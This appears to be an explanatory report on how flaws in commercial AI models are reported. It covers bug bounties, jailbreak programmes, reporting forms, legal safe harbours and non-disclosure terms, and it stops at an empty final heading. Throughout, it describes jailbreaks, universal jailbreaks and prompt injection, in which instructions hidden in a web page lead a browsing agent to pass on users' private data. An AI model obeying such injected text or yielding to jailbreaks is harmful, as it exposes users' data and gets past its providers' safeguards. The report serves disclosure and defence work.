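# Reporting flaws in commercial AI models and evaluating their providers independently: what exists and what is missing

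## Background: software disclosure and flaws in AI models

In AI flaw reporting, people outside an AI company tell the company, or others who can act, about dangerous faults in the models it sells. A provider is a company that develops a model and sells access to it, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and a finder is the person or organisation that discovers the fault. Providers test their models before release, but they cannot foresee every use, and some faults are discovered only when an outsider tries something the staff did not. In independent evaluation, outsiders deliberately test a model or examine the company behind it. Both practices borrow from computer security, where people have been working out for more than thirty years what someone who finds a security flaw in another company's software should do.

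### How disclosure works in ordinary software

When someone finds a security flaw in software, publishing it immediately warns users but also attackers, who benefit more from the news until a fix exists. Keeping quiet leaves users exposed to anyone else who finds the flaw. Coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD) is a compromise in which the finder privately notifies those who can fix the flaw, and the details are published after an agreed time. Much of the standard advice on CVD comes from the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which has coordinated software disclosures since 1988, according to its *CERT Guide to CVD*.

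The finder first writes privately to the software's maker, known in security as the vendor, describing the problem and usually including a demonstration. In July 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies in the United States, Japan, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom published advice for vendors, *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers*. It suggests acknowledging a report within two or three business days and keeping reports out of the customer-support queue, where staff may overlook them or accidentally disclose them.

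Next, the vendor tries to confirm the problem. Many reports fail at this step. Some are too vague to reproduce, and others describe a vulnerability the vendor already knows about, as CERT/CC warns in *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell*. If the report is valid and new, the vendor ranks it against the others by risk and starts working on a fix.

While engineers work on a repair, everyone who knows about the flaw keeps it secret. This period is called the embargo, and people argue most about its length. Complicated repairs take time, but a longer embargo gives others more time to find the flaw independently, and each additional party who knows about it makes a leak more likely. Under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, CERT/CC by default publishes a flaw 45 days after the first report, whether or not the vendor has a patch. It publishes sooner if attackers are already using the flaw, and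 later if the repair requires a change to something like an industry standard. CERT/CC defends the deadline by arguing that without a responsible route to publication, finders often feel they have no choice but to go public themselves to make the vendor act.

CISA recommends that, once a fix is ready, the vendor let the finder check it and have its developers look for the same kind of mistake elsewhere in the product. The vendor then publishes an advisory that describes the hole, its severity and what customers should do, and normally credits the finder. Customers still have to install the fix, and they are much less likely to do so if they don't know about the hole. Security agencies therefore dislike the "silent fix", where a vendor fixes a hole without mentioning it.

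Software disclosure relies on two shared reference systems. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list, which dates from 1999, when there was no common way of naming vulnerabilities, gives each publicly disclosed vulnerability its own number. CISA now sponsors the CVE Program. Abdullahi (2026) reported in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* that the list had passed 100,000 new entries for 2026 by mid-November. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates severity from 0 to 10, and the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) labels scores of 9.0 or higher "critical".

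A coordinator such as CERT/CC is optional in simple cases but useful when a vendor does not respond, when the finder and vendor are in dispute, or when the vulnerability is in a component that many vendors use in their products. In such cases, CERT/CC may brief anyone it trusts who can contribute to a solution before it publishes, including vendors whose products turn out to be unaffected.

### What counts as a flaw in a model

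"Flaw" is the broadest term. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a design for a common AI reporting form, defines it as a set of conditions or behaviours that allow someone or something to violate an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects of using the system. A flaw can exist without an attacker and before anyone has been harmed. An incident is an event that resulted in harm, loss or a breach of policy.

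A security vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can exploit. A bug in a chatbot service that lets one customer read another's conversations is a vulnerability, and it becomes an incident once somebody has read them. A chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice in reply to an honest question has a flaw, even though nobody has attacked it.

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards, so that it answers requests its provider has tried to make it refuse. A universal jailbreak works for a wide range of harmful requests. Longpre and colleagues use "universal" in a different sense, for flaws that affect many AI systems. A jailbreak that works on every forbidden topic with one company's model may fail on a rival's, which would make it universal only in the first sense.

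Jailbreaks do not fit easily into the older definition of a software vulnerability. The definition behind the CVE list, as Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) quote it in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, requires a weakness that harms the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a component. Someone who persuades a chatbot to explain how to make a poison has not read private data, altered files or interrupted the service, so on a strict reading none of these harms has occurred. Cattell and colleagues argue that many of the most serious public complaints about biased models would not qualify as vulnerabilities either.

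AI models also find many security holes in other people's software. Under OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), a security engineer reviews each hole that an automated system finds, and OpenAI then reports it privately to whoever maintains the software, with no fixed date for publication. The ordinary disclosure process can deal with these holes because they are faults in ordinary code. This report is about flaws in the models themselves, for which there is no settled disclosure process.

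### Why the software process fits models badly

Flaws in language models are harder to confirm than flaws in ordinary software. A vulnerability in ordinary software is usually either present or absent, and a vendor who follows the finder's steps will see the same result. A language model typically picks its words partly at random, so the same prompt may produce nine refusals and then a full answer. Cattell and colleagues describe this as a lack of distinct exploited and non-exploited states. A single bad answer is therefore weaker evidence of a flaw than a single successful break-in, and Longpre and Appel, in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, ask finders to state how often the bad output appears for the relevant prompts.

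Not every bad output needs a report. Cattell and colleagues give the example of a spam filter. Everyone expects it to miss some spam, and a report of one missed message, or even of thousands, may lead only to an update of the training data. A report of an easy way to get past the filter is much more useful. But Cattell and colleagues also note that some outputs are unacceptable even once, as when a Google image classifier labelled a Black person a gorilla. Deciding where an output falls between these extremes requires a case-by-case judgement that software vendors seldom have to make.

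It can also be hard to say which model had the flaw. Most commercial models run on the provider's servers, and the provider can change them without showing users a new version number. After a fix, nobody outside the company can reproduce the original behaviour to check what changed. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know the model, the version, the location and the route of access, because people use a model like Anthropic's Claude through a website, a programming interface and other companies' products. Most of the reporting forms the researchers surveyed asked only for the model's name or left the rest to an open text box.

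It can also be hard to know whom to tell about a flaw in an AI model. A technique that works on one company's model often works on another's, and Longpre and Appel call such flaws transferable. Many software products can also share a faulty component, but a software vendor can look up whether it uses that component. Companies build AI models into products without announcing it, so nobody has a full list of who might be affected. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) adds that several parties along the supply chain may each have a part in the remedy. This makes it difficult to decide how long an embargo should last. If the finder publishes after one provider repairs its model, every provider that had not heard of the problem is exposed. Waiting longer to bring them all in increases the risk of a leak.

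AI models differ from ordinary software most in how their flaws are repaired. A programmer can correct a faulty line of code and test that the flaw is gone. Removing a behaviour from a model may mean retraining it, changing its architecture or, as Cattell and colleagues note, redefining what it is for. The quicker remedy is often a filter, a second model that reads requests or answers and blocks the suspicious ones. Filters miss some attacks and block some innocent requests, and tightening one to stop more attacks usually blocks more innocent requests too. Cattell and colleagues give an example performance target for a malware detector that wrongly flags one harmless file in a thousand and misses one malicious file in ten. If a chatbot received ten million harmless requests a day, a filter that wrongly flagged one in a thousand would block ten thousand of them, including some from nurses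 and chemistry students with good reasons to ask. A provider may therefore have a good reason to leave a minor jailbreak open, while the vendor of a leaky database rarely has a good reason to leave the leak unfixed.

It is unclear how bad the trade-off is, because some defences generalise well from very few examples. In *Rapid Response* (2024), Alwin Peng and colleagues took single examples of known jailbreak techniques, had a model generate many similar ones, and trained a filter on the results. With one example of each technique, their best filter cut the success rate of similar attacks by a factor of more than 240, and that of attacks unlike the training examples by a factor of more than 15. That is much closer to a software patch than the pessimistic account suggests. These results come from a benchmark, though, and real attackers change their methods once a filter starts to catch them.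 The results also make reporting more valuable, because someone still has to supply the first example of each technique.

The last difficulty is that people disagree about what a flaw is. Cattell and colleagues define it more narrowly than Longpre and colleagues do, as unexpected behaviour outside the model's stated intent and scope. By that standard, the same output can be a flaw in one model and not in another. They contrast Meta's Llama 2, which came with extensive documentation of its intended behaviour, with a sparsely documented model that the French company Mistral meant for others to adapt. This definition gives both sides a text to argue from, but it also rewards vagueness, because a provider that promises little can hardly break its promises. Longpre and colleagues avoid this problem by counting implicit policies too, which leads to more argument about what those policies are.

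Disputes between finders and providers are hard for outsiders to settle. A finder may have picked the worst examples out of thousands, and a provider may dismiss a sound report by citing internal statistics that nobody else can see. Cattell and colleagues want an independent panel to rule on these disputes. Existing institutions have already been inconsistent. When the firm Skylight Cyber found a way to bypass Cylance's machine-learning malware detector, CERT issued a vulnerability note, but the problem never received a CVE number.

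### Who tests, and what they examine

How far to trust a finding depends partly on who made it. Longpre and Appel sort testing by its distance from the provider. The provider's own staff do first-party testing, outsiders contracted by the provider do second-party testing, and people with no contract with the provider do third-party testing. They allow for grey areas between these categories. A contractor may get access that the public never has, but the provider chose the contractor and can write limits into the agreement. A researcher without a contract can choose the question freely but usually has only the access that any customer can buy, and the terms of service may forbid the research. People also use "third-party evaluator" more loosely for any outside organisation that tests models, whether or not the provider pays it, so it is worth checking which meaning is intended.

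It also matters whether an outsider examines the model or the company's controls. Evaluating a model means running it and measuring what it does, such as how often a set of jailbreaks succeeds. Auditing a company's controls means checking whether the measures it describes exist and work, such as whether staff logged last month's jailbreak report and answered it within the time the company promises. Governing a company means having the authority to decide what it does next, including whether it delays a release because of that jailbreak. Executives and directors have this authority, as do regulators and courts where the law grants it.

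A company can keep perfect records of flaw reports while its model remains easy to jailbreak, and an evaluator can prove that a model is dangerous without having the power to keep it off the market. Many writers blur these distinctions by saying "audit" when they mean a test of the model. Cattell and colleagues describe a hypothetical model that an independent auditor certifies as free of demographic bias, but that later proves biased against a group the auditor never examined. The certificate was accurate about what the auditor had examined, but the people affected still need to hear about the problem, and someone still has to fix it.

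CERT/CC says participants in a disclosure repeatedly ask, "Who else needs to know what, and when?" For ordinary software, CERT/CC can give a rough answer, and its 45-day deadline puts some pressure on a vendor that would prefer to do nothing. For commercial AI models, it is much less settled who learns of a flaw and who can make the provider act.

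## Where model flaws can be reported

Where to report a flaw in a commercial model depends on the company and the kind of flaw. Someone who finds a way to read other customers' chats can usually report it to a security programme that has published rules and often pays a reward. But if they get the same company's model to give instructions for making a weapon, they may find only an application form, an email address or a feedback button.

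### Security holes and hijacked agents

AI providers handle ordinary security holes much as other software companies do. Many run a bug bounty, a programme that pays people for reports within its stated scope. OpenAI raised the rewards in its bounty for software vulnerabilities in November 2026. The core products it covers include ChatGPT, the coding tool Codex and the interface through which developers use OpenAI's models. Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, reports a base payment of up to $30,000 for a critical vulnerability in a core product and up to $100,000 for an exceptional one. Bonuses for well-documented reports and for regular contributors can bring the total to $172,000.

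The base payment was already capped at $100,000. The bigger change for most finders is lower down the scale, where the midpoints of the ranges for medium, high and critical findings more than quadrupled on average. The increase applies only to security vulnerabilities, so someone who has found a jailbreak doesn't benefit from it.

Some dangerous faults do not meet the definition of a security vulnerability, and in March 2026 OpenAI opened a public Safety Bug Bounty for them. Much of it concerns agents, models that act on a user's behalf, for example by browsing websites. An attacker can hide instructions in a web page so that an agent reading the page follows them and passes on the user's private data. OpenAI (2026) accepts reports of this attack, known as prompt injection, if it works at least half the time. This threshold is a sensible way to handle the randomness of model outputs, but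 it excludes some serious attacks. An attack that works one time in ten could still hurt many people if enough agents visit the page.

The programme also covers agents that take disallowed actions on OpenAI's website at scale, outputs that reveal company secrets about how its models reason, and ways of evading account bans. Tom Quinn, writing for the technology site Digit, put the top reward at $7,500. Jailbreaks are out of scope, and OpenAI gives the example of one that produces rude language or facts anyone could find with a search engine. OpenAI may reward other flaws case by case if they lead directly to user harm and have a discrete fix.

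Anthropic's bug bounty policy of 7 May 2026 similarly covers the company's infrastructure and code, and Anthropic promises to acknowledge vulnerability reports within three business days. It directs people who find jailbreaks, harmful outputs or hallucinations to an email address instead. Anthropic has closed its separate disclosure programme for security reports and now directs all such reports to the bounty programme.

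Google's bounty for AI products covers slightly more model behaviour. Longpre and colleagues found that it defines four categories of prompt attack and accepts three of them, while reports of content that breaks Google's policies go to other channels. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) report in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) also exclude jailbreaks and problems with model content.

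### Jailbreaks

Rich Barton-Cooper and Adam Gleave conclude in an essay that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper is a research manager at MATS, which trains AI safety researchers, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many developers before release. They know the reporting process as people who find flaws, but they are also arguing for changing it, so their account is worth comparing with the companies' own pages.

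OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) took applications from 23 April to 22 June and offered $25,000 to the first person to find a single prompt that got answers to all five of its biology safety questions. On 9 July OpenAI (2026) turned the bounty into an ongoing private programme and doubled the reward to $50,000. Applicants give their name, affiliation and experience, and those accepted sign a non-disclosure agreement. The programme moved to GPT-5.6 at the end of July. OpenAI said it would tell participating researchers about later changes in scope, but other people may not know which model the programme covers.

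Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* works in much the same way. It pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak that draws detailed answers to a set of harmful biology questions. Anthropic shares the questions only with accepted participants. They sign a non-disclosure agreement and in return get free access to a version of Anthropic's most advanced model, with its current filters, for authorised testing. This access is valuable because an outsider who runs the same tests on an ordinary account breaks the usage policy.

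Barton-Cooper and Gleave want bounties to run all year instead of for a month or two at a time. OpenAI had already made this change for biology when their essay appeared on 3 August, and Anthropic also describes its programme as ongoing. The essay describes both companies' bounties as covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but the companies' pages mention only biology. A jailbreak that produced instructions for a chemical weapon and nothing useful on biology would not meet the terms of either programme.

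Anthropic's programme for reporting cyber jailbreaks is much more open than its biology one. Anthropic launched it for the model Claude Fable 5 after the US government reportedly had access to that model suspended over its cyber capabilities. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing a non-disclosure agreement, but that Anthropic does not pay for submissions. They think the programme is more open because of outside pressure, not the severity of the risk, and the timing of the launch supports them. Another possible reason is that security researchers are used to publishing what they find, whereas a leaked answer about a pathogen stays dangerous after Anthropic has fixed the jailbreak.

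Anthropic's bug bounty policy gives an email address for reporting weapons jailbreaks, and its *Public Vulnerability Reporting*, an undated help page, offers a form for universal biology jailbreaks and doesn't mention an application. The essay therefore goes too far when it claims that a researcher outside the bounties has nowhere safe to report a weapons jailbreak. But Anthropic doesn't promise on either page to answer a jailbreak report by a certain date or to tell the finder what it did. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say they have needed personal contacts on the right teams to get attention for their findings, and most finders have no such contacts.

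The table shows the main routes at five providers, with the date of the terms or of the account describing them.

| Provider | Security vulnerabilities | Jailbreaks | Other model behaviour | Based on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Public bounty, up to $172,000 with bonuses (November 2026) | Biology: by application, up to $50,000, all year (July 2026) | Hijacked agents, leaked company secrets and account abuse: public bounty, up to $7,500 (March 2026) | Pogorelec, OpenAI and Quinn |
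| Anthropic | Bounty for infrastructure and code, all year (May 2026) | Biology: by application, up to $35,000, all year (undated). Cyber, Fable 5 only: open to anyone, unpaid (August 2026). Others: email (May 2026) | Email (May 2026) | Anthropic, Anthropic and Barton-Cooper and Gleave |
| Google | Bounty, including three of four categories of prompt attack (June 2026) | Feedback button or legal complaint in the product (August 2026) | Feedback button or legal complaint in the product (August 2026) | Longpre and colleagues and Barton-Cooper and Gleave |
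| Meta | In scope (August 2026) | Out of scope (August 2026) | Content problems out of scope (August 2026) | Barton-Cooper and Gleave |
| SpaceXAI | Bounty (August 2026) | Email, outside the bounty (August 2026) | Email, outside the bounty (August 2026) | Barton-Cooper and Gleave |

OpenAI's top reward for a biology jailbreak is less than a third of its top reward for a security vulnerability. Bounties also have to compete with what skilled finders could earn elsewhere, so the gap does not mean the company thinks jailbreaks are less dangerous. But it gives someone skilled at both a financial reason to look for software bugs.

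### Trying the other routes

Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried Google's reporting tools. A user can give an answer a thumbs-down and label it unsafe, but Google does not acknowledge the report, and the user cannot find out whether anyone acted on it. A user can also file a legal complaint explaining why the content is unlawful in their country, but Google warns that completing the form does not guarantee any action. Both tools are for complaints about a particular answer. Neither has a place to describe the method that produced it, which an engineer would need to know to stop a universal jailbreak.

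SpaceXAI excludes model problems from its bounty and gives an email address for reporting them. In October 2025, when the company was still xAI, Barton-Cooper sent that address a report of a universal jailbreak. The report had screenshots of several very harmful answers, including redacted step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. Barton-Cooper received only an automated reply.

This is one report to one company, and it is more than a year old. Staff may have read it and fixed the problem without replying, but a finder who hears nothing can't tell whether that happened or the email went unread, and so can't judge whether it is safe to publish. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that some companies prefer silence for legal reasons. A record of a known risk could help someone suing the company show negligence, and legal scholars were warning by 2024 that this might discourage developers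 from documenting risks. This motive is plausible, but the essay has no direct evidence that it explains xAI's silence, which could also be due to having too few staff to answer reports.

Google says it excludes jailbreaks from its bounty because fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts" and because reporting tools inside the product suit them better. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks based on a few examples. The *Rapid Response* experiments support this claim, at least on a benchmark.

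Google's argument is stronger against paying for jailbreaks than against receiving them. A bounty works best when each payment leads to one repair, and a company could pay repeatedly for examples of a weakness it already knows about and can't yet remove. OpenAI seems to share this concern, since it asks for a discrete fix before it will consider unlisted flaws for its Safety Bug Bounty. But Google could accept detailed reports without paying for them, as Anthropic does for cyber jailbreaks. Even if the full repair takes years, Google would learn which attacks work now and could watch for people using them.

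The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, has had a panel of outside experts grade AI developers' safety practices since 2024. Its Summer 2026 Safety Index examined responsible disclosure and bug bounties, among other things. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each got a C+ for risk assessment, Meta a D+ and SpaceXAI a D-. In the index, a C+ means "uneven validity or elicitation" and "little external input", where elicitation is how hard testers try to bring out a model's dangerous abilities. The grades are weaker evidence about flaw reporting than they might seem.

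These grades measure how well a company assesses the risks of its models, and a reporting channel is only a small part of that. Google DeepMind got the same grade as Anthropic, even though Anthropic has several routes for reporting jailbreaks and Google has a feedback button. The grades are better evidence of how little outside input even the leading companies use when they assess risk than of how good their reporting channels are.

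### What the forms ask for

A 2026 paper by Longpre and colleagues compares 12 prominent reporting systems. Four belong to AI developers, with two at OpenAI and one each at Anthropic and Google. Three belong to organisations that handle security reports: CERT/CC, CISA and MITRE. MITRE, a US non-profit, also maintains a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. The other five include the AI Incident Database and a monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation.

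Only three of the 12 let finders stay anonymous: Anthropic's security programme, CERT/CC and the AI Incident Database. Nine allow public disclosure and eight coordinate with other organisations, but someone who finds a jailbreak will probably face worse terms than these last two figures suggest. In the survey, the OpenAI and Anthropic programmes that allow disclosure are their security bounties, while their biology bounties require a non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI's form for reporting harmful content offers neither public disclosure nor coordination.

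Many of the AI researchers whom Longpre and colleagues spoke to did not know about OpenAI's and Anthropic's reporting channels, or which one to use for a given flaw. Even fewer knew about CERT/CC, CISA or MITRE. Some developers have two or three email addresses for different kinds of report. The researchers think this confusion is one reason people post jailbreaks on social media instead.

The forms also differ greatly in length. OpenAI's security form has seven fields, four of them compulsory, and MITRE's has 53, with 15 compulsory. When Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, people who find flaws asked for simple forms, while people who receive reports asked for detailed ones.

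If a report form doesn't ask which version of the model the finder used, the company has to write back and ask, and it may have changed the model by the time the finder answers. A detailed form avoids that delay and helps staff spot duplicates and urgent cases. But many finders are volunteers who came across the flaw while doing something else, and each extra question makes them more likely to give up. The company sees the vague reports that a short form lets through but never learns about the reports it loses to a long one, so it may be tempted to keep adding questions.

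Reporting takes more work when a flaw affects several companies. In its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, Anthropic asks finders to send a separate report to each affected organisation. By the survey's counts, someone who reported the same flaw to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI's security programme and CERT/CC would fill in at least 30 compulsory fields on four forms that classify flaws differently.

A longer form doesn't always collect more information. By the researchers' count, OpenAI's seven fields cover 11 kinds of information, while the AI Incident Database's 19 fields cover nine. A few open text boxes can collect a lot, but only if the finder knows what to include, and software can't easily sort the answers. A form can ease this trade-off by showing a question only when earlier answers make it relevant, as Longpre and colleagues do in their form, FLARE-AI.

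The survey found that only one of the 12 systems, the AI Incident Database, gives guidance on child sexual abuse material. Possessing such images can be a crime regardless of intent, so someone who saves one as evidence or attaches it to a report could break the law. The form needs to warn people before they collect anything.

### The flood of AI-written reports

Making reporting easier also makes it easier to send in worthless reports. AI models can now write a convincing vulnerability report in seconds, and a person may need hours to check whether it is true. In July 2026 the code-hosting company GitHub split its bug bounty into a public scheme and a private one (Hale, 2026, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*). If a large software company had trouble coping, an AI provider that invited anyone to send it jailbreaks might have more.

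GitHub's trouble was with reports about software. Jailbreak reports would probably cause a somewhat different problem, because many of them would be valid. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite research by one of them that found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple techniques that were already public. Anyone who automated a search like that could submit hundreds of valid reports about what might be only a handful of weaknesses. Anthropic's security bounty pays once for several vulnerabilities with the same underlying cause, and pays only the first person to report each one. Jailbreaks can't be traced to a faulty line of code, so it is much harder to tell when two of them have the same cause.

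Longer forms would be a poor defence against bad AI-written reports, because a model can fill in 53 fields as easily as seven. The extra questions would mostly deter volunteers, whom companies want to hear from. Asking for proof is better. In its security policy, Anthropic tells finders to check every vulnerability themselves and supply a working demonstration. Its staff may close AI-written reports that are false or merely theoretical, but the policy doesn't forbid using AI to find or describe a flaw. OpenAI instead began paying more for high-quality reports in November, several months after GitHub's restructuring, so it evidently still expects to gain from having more people look for flaws.

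Jailbreak reports are also easier to check than software bug reports, because a provider can automate much of the work. It can run the submitted prompt a hundred times against a fixed set of forbidden questions and count how often the model answers. Most worthless reports would fail this test. An expert would still need to review the rest, since a model's confident answer about a pathogen may be wrong and therefore much less dangerous.

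Removing the reward, as Anthropic has done for cyber jailbreaks, gives people less reason to send in reports in bulk, but it also gives serious finders less reason to take part. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that Anthropic itself has warned that a malicious researcher might sell a jailbreak on the black market if no legitimate channel pays well.

The other option is to admit only selected people, as the biology bounties do. This keeps the number of reports manageable, but it excludes anyone who finds a serious jailbreak by chance but has no affiliation or track record to support an application. GitHub runs a public scheme alongside a private one, which seems a better approach for AI providers. Known finders could get quick attention and early access, while everyone else could send reports that software would test before staff read them.

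## Legal protection and confidentiality for finders

A finder who tests jailbreaks without permission breaks the provider's usage policy and risks losing their account. *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) argues that AI companies discourage safety research by implicitly threatening to ban people who demonstrate flaws. A banned finder can't check whether the company has fixed the flaw.

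Terms of service can also rule out milder work. Cohen and Sherrets of HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties for other firms, point out in *HackerOne Joins Call for Action on AI Third-Party Evaluation and Flaw Disclosure* that these terms often prohibit "reverse engineering" and "automatic data collection". Read broadly, a ban on automatic data collection would cover a script that sends the same prompt a hundred times, as a careful finder would do to measure how often a jailbreak succeeds.

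### Computer-misuse and copyright law

The main US anti-hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, prohibits accessing a computer without authorisation. A person who types a forbidden request into a chatbot they pay for has a better defence than someone who breaks into a server, but that defence could still fail. In 2022, according to the news site CyberScoop, the Department of Justice announced that it would no longer seek charges under the Act for good-faith security research. The policy applies only to federal prosecutors, so companies can still bring civil claims. It also covers only security research, which may not include testing whether a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice. HackerOne has urged the department to extend the policy to AI research.

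Copyright law is a less obvious risk. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits getting around technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, including software. Every three years the Librarian of Congress can grant temporary exemptions on the advice of the Copyright Office. In October 2024 the Office rejected a proposed exemption for research on the "trustworthiness" of AI systems, according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024). Another federal agency, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, had supported an exemption. Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout* reports that Shira Perlmutter, the head of the Office, accepted that the research was important but thought the researchers' difficulties came from companies' control over their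 own platforms, not from section 1201.

The Copyright Office also takes the view that common AI research techniques do not violate section 1201, as Alger (2024) reports in *US Copyright Office states common AI research does not violate DMCA*. Someone who only writes prompts therefore faces little risk under that section. But the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* warns that the Office's view is not an exemption. A researcher who breaks encryption to study an AI system for a purpose other than security probably still violates section 1201.

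No Section 1201 exemption for AI safety research was in force in early December 2026. The U.S. Copyright Office plans to recommend renewing every existing exemption except one for repairing medical devices, according to its *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*. It has sorted requests for new or wider exemptions into ten classes. Supporters have until 7 December to comment and opponents until 22 February 2027, and the next set of exemptions starts in October 2027.

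If Perlmutter is right about where the difficulty lies, a new exemption would help finders less than its supporters hope. It would remove one possible legal claim against finders, but a provider could still close any finder's account. A promise from the provider would help most finders more than an exemption would.

### What a safe harbour promises

A safe harbour is a provider's promise not to sue, report or ban a finder who does research in good faith within stated rules. Many providers promise less, and a safe harbour binds only the company that offers it. Anthropic, for example, excludes systems that belong to its contractors and service providers, even if they have an Anthropic web address. A safe harbour doesn't bind prosecutors either, although a charge of unauthorised access would be hard to sustain if the company said it had authorised the research.

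HackerOne's *Safe Harbor* has two standard statements that customers can adopt separately. The older one protects research on ordinary websites and software, and HackerOne turns it on by default for new programmes. The newer one, which HackerOne (2026) announced on 20 January 2026, protects people who probe a model's behaviour or get past its safeguards, but companies have to opt in.

The older statement may not protect jailbreak research because its definition of good faith requires access "solely" to test, investigate or correct a security flaw or vulnerability, in a way designed to avoid harm. A chatbot that describes how to make a poison may have no security vulnerability in the usual sense. A finder could argue that a safeguard is a security measure, so a way past it is a security flaw. That argument might well succeed, but few volunteers want to be the first to test it in court.

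Anthropic's terms have the same gap. In its May 2026 bounty policy, Anthropic promises not to take legal action against people who research and disclose vulnerabilities under the policy, but it puts jailbreaks out of scope. Its older disclosure policy, last updated in February 2025, also excludes red-teaming and adversarial testing of its models. Anthropic invites jailbreak reports by email in both documents, so it seems unlikely to sue someone for sending one, but the finder has no written promise that Anthropic won't. Neither safe harbour mentions closed accounts.

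Anthropic also decides "in our sole determination" whether a finder acted in good faith, although it generally presumes good faith if the finder followed its rules. HackerOne advises against letting the company decide alone. It says the two sides should agree on what counts as good faith, or look to common practice if they can't, and that a company should not withdraw protection retroactively.

A company can refuse to pay for jailbreaks and still protect the people who look for them. In a 2024 version of its bug bounty policy, OpenAI ruled jailbreaks out of scope but promised safe harbour for research on "model issues" that followed the policy. OpenAI also said the policy took precedence over any conflicting agreement.

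### Proposals and their adoption

Klyman and colleagues called for a safe harbour in June 2024, pointing out that Congress encouraged protections for security research but not for AI safety research. In February 2025, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* reported that no major developer yet offered comprehensive protection for outside evaluators.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a March 2025 paper by 34 authors from universities, HackerOne, Google, Microsoft and elsewhere, proposes a fuller solution and includes legal language for providers to adopt. According to Longpre and Appel, two of its authors, the main commitment is that a provider publishes rules of engagement for researchers and promises not to take legal action without evidence that someone broke them. Under Anthropic's wording, by contrast, a finder depends on the company's opinion of their good faith.

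Rules of engagement from software security would need some adaptation for AI models. Anthropic's bounty rules, for instance, require finders to stay out of other people's accounts, to exploit a vulnerability no further than they need to prove it exists, and not to make payment a condition of disclosure. A jailbreak finder can easily follow most of these rules, but the limit on exploitation is harder to follow because a provider may dismiss a jailbreak as trivial unless the finder shows that the model gave detailed and dangerous answers.

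The 2025 proposal, as Longpre and Appel summarise it, covers legal action but not the more common threat of account suspension. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes that safe harbours also protect researchers from suspension. Researchers would have to show that they had met the conditions, so they would not have blanket immunity. Providers could make most of these promises in their terms of service without waiting for a law.

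There is little sign that the leading providers have done so. HackerOne's record of Anthropic's bounty policy from May 2026 has a blank entry for the AI safe harbour. So does its record for a disclosure programme that Anthropic has since closed, even though Anthropic had adopted the security safe harbour there. The blank entries don't show that Anthropic refused the AI terms, and it may have adopted them since. But in August Barton-Cooper and Gleave still thought existing safe harbours might not clearly apply to jailbreaks, because companies so often exclude jailbreaks from their security programmes. Of these companies, OpenAI has come closest to the 2025 proposal, with a promise it made more than two years ago, in 2024.

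For now, the clearest protection for someone who wants to jailbreak a model is admission to a private bounty, where the company authorises the testing. In exchange, the finder must accept the company's confidentiality terms.

### What finders may publish

OpenAI stated in April 2026 that the non-disclosure agreement for its biology bounty covers "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications". Anthropic lets participants in its biology bounty say that the programme exists and that they take part in it, but they need Anthropic's consent to disclose any jailbreak, "even resolved ones". Anthropic's cyber jailbreak programme for Fable 5 is very different, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave.

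| Programme | Who may submit | What finders may publish, and when | May they tell other affected companies? | May they tell a government? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biology | Accepted applicants who sign a non-disclosure agreement | No findings, with no end date given | No exception given | No exception given |
| Anthropic, biology | Accepted applicants who sign a non-disclosure agreement | Jailbreaks only with Anthropic's consent, even after a fix | Only with Anthropic's consent | Only with Anthropic's consent |
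| Anthropic, cyber (Fable 5) | Anyone, with no agreement | Findings, once they have coordinated the timing with Anthropic | Yes | Not mentioned |

The agreements may contain exceptions that the companies leave out of their public pages, but the published terms are one-sided. Anthropic may use, share and publish submissions to the biology bounty indefinitely, so it could publish a paper describing a jailbreak that the finder may not discuss. Anthropic also promises people who find ordinary security holes that it will "never attempt to restrict" them from reporting similar holes to other companies. Someone who finds a leaky database is therefore freer to warn Anthropic's competitors than someone who finds a way to get weapons advice from several companies' models.

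The survey table by Longpre and colleagues marks both companies as allowing public disclosure, but it covers their security forms, not their biology bounties. Even for the security forms, the mark means only that the process includes some way to make an issue public. A company can qualify even if it decides when publication happens, as Anthropic does when it tells finders to wait for its written confirmation. A reader who relied on the table to decide whether to publish a jailbreak could break a non-disclosure agreement.

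### The case for confidentiality

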